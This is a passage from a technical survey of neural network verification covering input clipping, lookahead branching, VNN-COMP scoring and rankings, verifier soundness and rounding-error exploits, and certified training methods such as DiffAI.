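Zhou and colleagues' own method uses information that verifiers had previously discarded. When a bound fails to prove a property on the whole region, it often still proves it on part of it. In the example, x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 proves the claim wherever x1 + 0.5·x2 is below 1.25. Neither input can exceed 1, so any remaining point must have x1 ≥ 0.75 and x2 ≥ 0.5, which leaves a box with about 3 percent of the square's area. On this box x3 is at least 1.25 and x6 at most 0.5, so x7 and x8 are both positive.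 Then x11 = 2·x3 + 1, which is at most 5, and the proof is complete without splitting a ReLU.

Shrinking the input box in this way is called relaxed clipping, and it takes only a simple formula. Complete clipping keeps the exact shape of the remaining region and uses it to tighten the bounds of selected hidden neurons directly. With one constraint, the verifier finds the best value of a single multiplier by sorting. With several constraints, it goes through them in turn. This was about 880 times faster than a standard linear-programming solver, even when the researchers stopped the solver after ten iterations. The constraints can come from ReLU splits as well as from the output bound.

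The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on three benchmarks where it splits the input region. Times are totals over the properties proved.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| acasxu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
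| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

The 96 percent reduction in cases on lsnc cut the running time by only 27 percent, because each case took longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time. Across all three benchmarks, clipping led to just one additional proof.

Clipping made more difference on harder problems. For a controller meant to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished the proof in 22 hours, but still needed more than a billion cases. On image networks, where the verifier splits ReLUs, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131 out of 200 on CIFAR-100, and from 25 to 27 out of a possible 29 on oval22.

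### Lookahead branching

FSB tries out one split before choosing. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate a split for each ReLU on a shortlist, then a second split inside each resulting case. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only for the first few rounds, where a bad choice does the most harm, and then return to the usual rule.

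The scoring favours splits that make progress in both cases. One version counts how many other ReLUs become stable in each case, a in one and b in the other, and gives the split a score of ab / (a + b + 1). A split that stabilises five in each case scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8.

On problems that needed branch and bound, lookahead made α,β-CROWN's search 15 to 24 percent faster on average, depending on the network, and raised the number solved from 411 to 413. The gains were larger in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, probably because the rules that lookahead replaced there didn't try out any splits. With lookahead, Marabou solved 47 of the 235 properties in one benchmark, up from 30. On MNIST networks, the change ranged from 3 fewer solved to 11 more, out of 500.

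Whether lookahead saves time depends on how hard the problem is. Davis and colleagues give one property that Marabou solved in 0.2 seconds without lookahead and 2.5 seconds with it, and another that took 538 seconds without it and 66 seconds with it.

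## Why did α,β-CROWN overtake the ETH verifiers in VNN-COMP?

Papers on verifiers usually report results on networks that their authors chose, and sometimes quote running times measured on other groups' machines. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, aims to compare verifiers more fairly. In its first edition, in 2020, each team tested its own tool and reported the results. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the tools themselves and ranked them. α,β-CROWN was ahead of the ETH verifiers from the first ranking on. It won the 2021 edition, in which ERAN took part, and finished ahead of MN-BaB in 2022.

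### The rules

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one MNIST classifier with 100 images. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, which allows six one-hour instances or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

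All the tools run on rented Amazon machines that cost about the same, which was three dollars an hour in 2022. In 2026, teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, 32 with a newer GPU, or 8 with an older one.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer is 150 points, up from 100 in 2021 and 2022. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. The fastest tools used to get one or two extra points per instance, but the organisers had dropped this bonus by 2025.

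The organisers then normalise the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportional share. A tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so small benchmarks count as much as large ones. In 2026, one benchmark had 12 instances and another had 1,080, so an instance was worth about 8 points in the first and less than 0.1 in the second. A tool that can't run a benchmark misses out on up to 100 points.

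Penalties can also change the final ranking. In 2026, NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, answered 963 of the 1,080 instances in the largest benchmark correctly, but 86 penalties reduced its score there to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

Since 2024, the entrants have voted on which benchmarks count. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of them form the regular track, which determines the main ranking, and others with at least one vote form the extended track. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool can't handle, so the regular track probably leans towards problems that existing tools can at least attempt.

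### The rankings

| Year | First | Second | Third | ETH entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | ERAN and OVAL | ERAN |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | MN-BaB |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | None |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | None |

The 2021 scores, out of a possible 800, were 779.7 for α,β-CROWN, 705.0 for VeriNet from Imperial College London, 643.4 for ERAN and 581.8 for OVAL from Oxford. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) explain in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* why ERAN shared third place with OVAL despite its higher score. The organisers subtract each tool's start-up time, measured on trivial networks. ERAN started faster when it used only the CPU, and when the organisers subtracted that shorter time from all its runs, it scored 581.1, just behind OVAL's 582.0. With separate corrections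 for the CPU and GPU runs, ERAN was clearly ahead. The order also depended on how the organisers judged conflicting answers, since tools didn't yet have to supply counterexamples.

MN-BaB's second place in 2022 was a better result, in a field of eleven. By 2025 the lab no longer entered a tool.

ETH also helped run the competition. Mark Niklas Müller, who worked on both the ERAN and MN-BaB entries, was joint first author of the 2022 report, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), and co-authored a review of the first three competitions. ETH had no author on the next two reports, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues,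 2024).

VNN-COMP organisers commonly compete. In 2026 they included developers of Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and several other entries, but nobody from the α,β-CROWN team. The organisers publish the raw results and scoring scripts, so anyone can check the ranking.

### What explains the lead?

GPUs help to explain α,β-CROWN's lead over many of the other entrants, but the ETH verifiers ERAN and MN-BaB used them too. Bak and colleagues noted that tools using a GPU generally did better in 2021, although VeriNet came second that year without one. Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools of 2026 combine fast bounds on a GPU with branch and bound.

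The tools' use of the GPU seems to have mattered more. α,β-CROWN could run its whole search on the GPU, whereas ERAN computed its initial bounds there and then passed linear and mixed-integer programs to a solver on the CPU. ERAN therefore needed both a strong GPU and a strong CPU, and its developers reported that one slowed down the other on the competition's GPU machine.

The α,β-CROWN team did use a solver on four of the nine benchmarks in 2021 to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, and found this helpful even with the GPU machine's weak CPU. The solver ran before branch and bound began, so the search didn't have to wait for it on every subproblem.

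ERAN had two further handicaps in 2021. It was the only entrant whose arithmetic fully accounted for rounding errors, except those in the solver. This required 64-bit numbers and four times as many operations, which together could make it up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. ERAN also used the same relaxations for every instance in a benchmark, so in incomplete mode it could stop without a proof before the time limit, even though a more computationally intensive relaxation might have produced one. These details come from the ERAN team's description, and nobody measured how many points ERAN lost to each handicap.

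OVAL used many of the same methods as α,β-CROWN. It ran on a GPU, took many of its bounds from β-CROWN, chose its splits with FSB and needed no external solver, but it finished 198 points behind. Up to 100 of those points come from a benchmark of residual networks that OVAL didn't enter. OVAL's developers also list no support for sigmoid, which half the instances in another benchmark required. The range of supported networks therefore accounts for a large part of α,β-CROWN's lead over OVAL. It is a poor explanation for the lead over the ETH tools, because ERAN and MN-BaB, like α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark.

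MN-BaB's loss to α,β-CROWN in 2022 is harder to explain. Both ran branch and bound on a GPU, and MN-BaB's joint constraints no longer set it apart because α,β-CROWN gained cutting planes that year through GCP-CROWN. Müller and colleagues don't separate the effect of the cutting planes from that of better engineering or faster code.

Tuning doesn't distinguish the two tools either. MN-BaB's developers selected its modes by hand for each benchmark or type of network, and α,β-CROWN used different solvers on different benchmarks. A tool can also do well without tuning. NeuralSAT, which uses the same settings on every benchmark, came second in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers still hope to reduce tuning in future editions.

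The best explanation for α,β-CROWN's lead in the later years is that its team kept developing one tool. After GCP-CROWN, the team added BICCOS, Clip-and-Verify, and a branching method for nonlinear functions other than ReLU. ETH, by contrast, entered ERAN in 2021 and a new program in 2022, and only Müller and Vechev were on both teams. Continued work can't explain the 2021 victory, but it helps explain why α,β-CROWN still leads even though its competitors know its methods well.

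The α,β-CROWN team's role in proposing benchmarks doesn't seem to explain the tool's high scores. In 2026 the team contributed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 and fell short only on three of its team's own seven.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The table shows seven of the tools and the number of instances each solved out of 3,373 in the regular track.

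| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

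Vibecheck was the surprise. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name comes from "vibe coding", or describing what a program should do and letting an AI write the code. Bak wrote about the experience in a July 2026 post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

Vibecheck combines many known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's tuned slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It tied with α,β-CROWN on 13 benchmarks, beat it on two and lost on nine. More than half of the overall gap of 65 points comes from a single benchmark on traffic signs, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. Normalisation turned that difference into 39 points.

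This result weakens the idea that a leading verifier requires years of accumulated code, since an AI agent did enough of the programming to bring a new tool within 3 percent of the winner's score. It doesn't show that expertise is unnecessary, because Bak has developed verifiers for years and has helped organise the competition since at least 2021. The algorithms and earlier years' benchmarks and results were also public by then. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, which Wehbe also worked on, solved 1,378 instances in the same competition.

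### Abstract interpretation without ETH

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the closest of the leading tools to the approach that AI2 and DeepZ introduced. It encloses the reachable values in several kinds of zonotope. On small problems it splits the input region, and on larger ReLU networks it splits neurons and uses a GPU. It came third in 2025 without a GPU and third again in 2026 with one.

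PyRAT's results depend heavily on the type of problem. It solved every instance of five regular benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, which covers aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, it found 88 proofs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark about the stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 68.

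PyRAT did better with a new kind of property. In 2026 the organisers introduced a format for claims that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. Zonotopes suit such claims because two outputs can share noise symbols. On one extended-track benchmark in this format, based on ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also uses zonotopes and pushes large batches of them through a network on a GPU. It splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that might violate the property. It came fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. It solved 184 of 186 instances on ACAS Xu but scored nothing on the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

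α,β-CROWN is close to the ETH work, since CROWN and DeepPoly are nearly the same method. Other teams have used DeepPoly more directly. Marabou, for example, ran it in 2021 to tighten its bounds before the main search. So the lab's bounding method is still used in the competition, although its own tools no longer are.

### How hard are the benchmarks?

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the regular instances in 2026. To judge what this means, it helps to look at SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built as a deliberately basic entry. SuperSimple first runs a PGD attack. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN. It never splits a problem into cases. It still solved 46 percent of the instances, although it lost many points to penalties.

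The 46 percent consists mostly of successful attacks. SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27 percent as many proofs. Disproving a false claim is often easy, and the more elaborate methods make a difference in finding proofs.

These totals also depend heavily on one benchmark, the 1,080 instances on small sentence classifiers mentioned earlier, which make up almost a third of the regular track. SuperSimple solved 823 of them and α,β-CROWN solved them all. Without this benchmark, SuperSimple's share falls to 32 percent, while α,β-CROWN's falls only to 91 percent.

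Some benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate the best tools. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on networks that classify malware. Nine tools solved all 60 instances of a benchmark on aircraft taxiing. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of about two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

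Other benchmarks are hard by design. The α,β-CROWN team had removed the images on which plain CROWN already succeeds from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) benchmarks. SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 266 of 400 instances. No tool proved any property on the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks restrict the weights in most layers to −1 and 1. On a new benchmark of networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 instances undecided.

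The 94 percent is therefore the success rate on a particular collection of problems, not the chance of verifying a network from ordinary use. It also depends on how the test networks were trained. When the α,β-CROWN team prepared its residual networks for the 2022 competition, it found that PGD training alone produced networks it could not verify, while certified training alone produced inaccurate networks that even interval bounds could verify easily, so it used a mixture of the two. Two of the resulting CIFAR-100 networks were still in use in 2026, and they classify only 53 and 55 percent of unperturbed test images correctly.

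### How large are the networks?

A network's size is a surprisingly poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The next table compares the number of parameters (weights and biases) with the number of input values that may vary. The last column shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
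| TLLVerifyBench, specially structured networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The TLLVerifyBench and cGAN networks can have tens of millions of parameters, but only a few input values vary, so a verifier can split the input region efficiently, as it does for controllers. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but every pixel can change, and α,β-CROWN left a fifth of the instances undecided.

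VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons and 150,528 input values per image, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which is impressive engineering because the tool has to propagate bounds through the whole network. But the properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the entire image, and if only a few pixels change, most of the network's ReLUs are likely to be stable. The result does not show that verifiers can prove robustness for VGG-16 at the radii common on smaller networks.

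In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), Brix, Müller and colleagues observed that the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. The 2022 competition added VGG-16, and four years later no benchmark had a network with more parameters.

Some benchmarks now have larger inputs. An extended-track benchmark from Collins Aerospace has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million varying inputs, eight times as many inputs as VGG-16. A larger input region makes counterexamples easier to find and properties harder to prove, and in 2026 four tools solved all six of the benchmark's instances by finding counterexamples.

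## Can a verifier's verdict be trusted?

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A verdict of "proved" usually comes with no such evidence, so users have to trust the verifier. Three kinds of mistake can make the verdict false. An abstract transformer may be mathematically flawed and omit values that a layer can produce. The code may contain a bug even if the mathematics is right. Or the mathematics and code may be right for exact real numbers, while the computers that run the verifier and the network round their results.

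### Mistakes in the mathematics

Singh and colleagues proved by hand that each of DeepPoly's transformers is sound. For an unstable ReLU, they had to show that the two lines enclose the graph wherever x is between l and u:

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

The lower line is safe because λ is between 0 and 1, so λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x otherwise. The upper line starts at 0 and rises, so it is never negative. It is also never below x, because x(u − l) ≤ u(x − l) simplifies to −lx ≤ −lu, which holds whenever x ≤ u.

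The other proofs are longer, and finding any errors in them depends on careful readers. The printed proof for sigmoid and tanh reverses the condition for where the curve bends upwards, but the error is harmless because the rest of the argument uses the correct condition. Still, every new type of layer needs a new proof, and a proof on paper doesn't show that the code is correct.

### Bugs that cross-checking misses

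VNN-COMP checks for errors mainly by comparing tools' results. On hard instances, no tool may find a counterexample, so a false proof can earn full points. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image classifier unrelated to abstract transformers. No entrant found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

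Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves:

1. They choose a random input and plant a counterexample near a corner of the ball around it.
2. They train the network to misclassify the planted point, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the point easier to find.
3. At the same time, they use PGD training to make the network classify the rest of the ball correctly. They keep reusing the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, because training on only the newest ones undid earlier progress.
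4. They attack the finished network with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They keep only the planted counterexamples that survive.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 input values. Each network also comes with ten ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false. In two of the networks, the researchers measured how far the hidden counterexamples lay from a correctly classified input, and the distance averaged less than 0.001.

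α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on ReLUs, each "proved" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small blocks of values. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the blocks had no gaps or overlaps between them. For other layouts, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the mistake. The library's developers have since fixed it.

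The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in three networks, one with tanh and two vision transformers. Its developers again suspect the connection to the solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could run the vision transformers. Every tool passed on ordinary convolutional and fully connected networks. A benchmark like this can expose bugs only in the types of layers it includes.

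### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list eight tools with wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track. The other five had none.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
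| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The penalty counts combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. The second kind probably accounts for most of Agate's penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, describes a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. This fits Agate's 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 662 real violations. But Agate also had 15 penalties on a power-grid benchmark where no tool found more than six violations, so some of its verdicts were probably wrong too.

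A low count is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if those outputs don't violate it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs, and it tied for first place on two benchmarks.

ACT's result on the vision transformers also deserves suspicion. It reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, managed 123. But on CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127. Nobody has shown that its 200 proofs are wrong, and ACT may handle these networks better. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most instances with known adversarial examples and warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Because scores are relative to the best tool, ACT's result reduced α,β-CROWN's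 score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, turns logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Fifty puzzles have a solution and fifty don't, so the right verdict is known for every instance. The organisers plan to look into using known answers in scoring.

### Rounding

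Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. In that format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which varies between programs and between processors.

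Like DeepZ, DeepPoly accounts for rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval with its ends rounded outwards. Back-substitution uses a coefficient's sign to choose between a neuron's upper and lower lines. If the interval contains both positive and negative numbers, DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical bounds instead. For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can also make the upper line cut through the curve, which happens often when the perturbations are small. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses a box instead.

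Few developers of leading tools, apart from ERAN's, promise that their tools account for rounding. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction in the 2025 competition. In 2026, they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU and claimed soundness only for the CPU.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit a verifier that ignores rounding. They chose MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the exact encoding of a network to a mixed-integer solver. Their networks were small PGD-trained classifiers for MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, and CIFAR-10, at 2/255. The attack has three steps:

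1. Take an image that MIPVerify has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Making it darker by another factor of about 0.0000001 would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the ball where the correct class has its smallest lead.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors in the running network tip it into the wrong class.

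They tested 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a deep-learning library. The table shows for how many images they found a misclassified input that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
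| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of which used Winograd, a faster method with larger rounding errors. The experiment shows that a complete verifier's "proved" may not hold against someone who can choose the image. Jia and Rinard adjusted each image until the proof had almost no slack, so the result doesn't show that proofs for ordinary photographs are often wrong.

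Looser verifiers are partly protected by accident. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness so close to the limit. To get a wrong verdict from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. They set one neuron's bias so that, in exact arithmetic, the neuron's input never rises above 0 in the chosen ball and its output is always 0. The rival class has a constant score of 0.0000001. CROWN proves that the rival always scores higher, but in the running network rounding errors can push the neuron's output above that score, and they did so on all five implementations.

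This would matter if a company used a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. Requiring a minimum margin would not solve the problem, because the supplier can multiply the scores by ten million in the last layers, enlarging the rounding error until it looks like an ordinary margin. Jia and Rinard also reject verifying a slightly larger radius than needed, since nothing guarantees that the increase is enough.

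DeepPoly's outward rounding is a better defence, but it too depends on how the network runs. Jia and Rinard write that it covers convolutions computed as direct sums of products. Computing them with the Winograd algorithm, or on a chip that uses a shorter number format such as bfloat16, could invalidate the guarantee unless the verifier's developers adapt the analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover. Another solution is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes that are large compared with any rounding error. Rounding each result to the nearest permitted value then removes the error, but the network has to be built this way from the start.

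### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples whose inputs violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. The example network's output x11 has a maximum of 5 on the square, so the claim that it stays below 5.0002 is true. But if a tolerance of 0.0001 lets both inputs reach 1.0001, the output rises to 5.0004. One tool could then prove the claim while another "disproved" it, and the organisers could count both answers as correct.

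Under the new rule, the input must lie exactly within the stated region. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of the same software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets 10 points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for it.

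So two contradictory answers can still both earn points in a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, and that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system and invalid on another. The fixed software makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but it doesn't show what the network would do on other systems.

### Checking the proof instead of the prover

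Testing a verifier's bounds while it runs is a safeguard that takes little computation. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall within the bounds it has computed. For the example network, the input (1, 1) gives x7 = 2, which is within DeepPoly's range of [0, 3]. A value outside the range would reveal an error, but the samples may miss the inputs where the bounds are wrong.

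A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. The three-case proof that x11 is below 5.25 shows why checking can be much simpler than searching. The checker has to confirm that the three cases cover every input and that the inequalities in each case give a bound below 5.25. It doesn't need the code that chose the splits or tuned the slopes, so a bug in that code can't get a false proof accepted, though it can make the search fail.

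Proofs for larger networks can be enormous, because a search like β-CROWN's can produce hundreds of thousands of cases and a checker would have to go through every case that remains at the end. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier, whereas their benchmark can test any tool. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, although its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

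Even a checked proof applies only to the network and property written in it. If the checker assumes exact real arithmetic, the proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. The checker could also have a bug, but a short program that only checks inequalities is much easier to inspect than a full verifier.

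## How is a network trained to be provable?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a labelled example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends only on the correct class's lead over each rival. If m_k is the lead over class k, then

loss = log(1 + sum over k ≠ y of e^(−m_k))

so a larger lead over any rival makes the loss smaller. Robust training replaces the loss at the training input x with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it. With θ for the network's weights and biases, the goal is to

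minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(x′, y; θ) ]

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) attribute this min-max formulation to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would require this for every image at every step, so practical methods estimate the maximum instead.

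PGD training, also from Madry and colleagues, estimates the maximum loss in the ball from below. It attacks each training image and then lowers the loss at the input the attack found. That loss can't exceed the maximum, but it may be far below it. Certified training estimates the maximum from above by putting a verifier's lower bound on each lead into the loss formula. No input in the ball can have smaller leads than these bounds, so none can have a higher loss than the formula gives.

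In the example network, the first class's lead over the second is at least 1 everywhere on the square, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.31. An attack can find a loss of at most 0.31. DeepZ's lower bound of 0.25 on the lead gives a loss of 0.58, and the box lower bound of −1 gives a loss of 1.31.

### Why attacks alone don't make proofs easy

A network can have a low loss at every input an attack tries and still be vulnerable. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A seemingly robust network classified an image of an 8 correctly even after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points. An exhaustive search within the same radius, 0.1, found an input that the network classified as a 2.

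A verifier may be unable to prove that a PGD-trained network is robust, even if it is, because PGD training doesn't account for how loose the verifier's bounds are. Suppose a neuron computes 10·a − 10·b, where a and b lie in [0, 2] and are equal on every real input. Its value is always 0, so it doesn't affect any attack, and PGD training gives no reason to change its weights. Box analysis, however, gives it the range [−20, 20]. A zonotope would cancel the two terms if a and b shared their symbols, but each unstable ReLU adds its own slack, and PGD training doesn't penalise unstable ReLUs either. Singh and colleagues write in their monograph that adversarially trained models still can't be proved safe in most cases.

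Certified training puts the verifier's bounds in the loss, so gradient descent makes the bounds tighter as well as reducing the network's errors. The verifier has to run at every training step, and its output has to be a differentiable function of the weights, which rules out a long branch-and-bound search.

### DiffAI

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained on such an upper bound before the ETH group did. They enclosed the reachable values in a convex region and used a linear program to bound the loss over that region. The dual of that program has the form of another deep network, so ordinary training software can differentiate it. Computing the bounds is slow, however. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured two minutes per epoch (one pass through the training set) for a later, faster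 version of the method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, instead trained with the abstract domains of AI2. Their system, DiffAI, works as follows:

1. Enclose the ball around a training image in an abstract shape.
2. Push the shape through the network with abstract transformers.
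3. Compute a loss from the worst outputs that the final shape contains.
4. Differentiate this loss with respect to the weights, and take a step that lowers it.

The transformers can be differentiated because they consist of additions, multiplications, absolute values and maxima, which, like ReLU, have derivatives everywhere except at isolated kinks. For a neuron that computes w1·z1 + w2·z2, the box radius is |w1|·r1 + |w2|·r2, where r1 and r2 are the radii of z1 and z2. The derivative with respect to a positive w1 is r1, so this part of the gradient most strongly shrinks the weights on the inputs with the largest radii.

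DiffAI can use boxes, zonotopes or a hybrid of the two. An ordinary zonotope gains a noise symbol at every unstable ReLU, which makes training slow. The hybrid keeps the symbols for the input perturbation but stores the errors from ReLUs as a separate radius for each neuron and carries that radius forward by the box rule. In the example network, the hybrid with DeepZ's ReLU rule gives an upper bound of 6 on x11, compared with 5.5 for the zonotope and 7 for the box.

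A network can make its bounds very tight by ignoring its input. DiffAI therefore combines the loss on the shape with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. Mirman, Singh and Vechev later added a small language for describing such combinations, as well as layers that adjust the precision of the analysis partway through the network, in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019). They used these to train ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which were much larger than earlier networks with provable defences.

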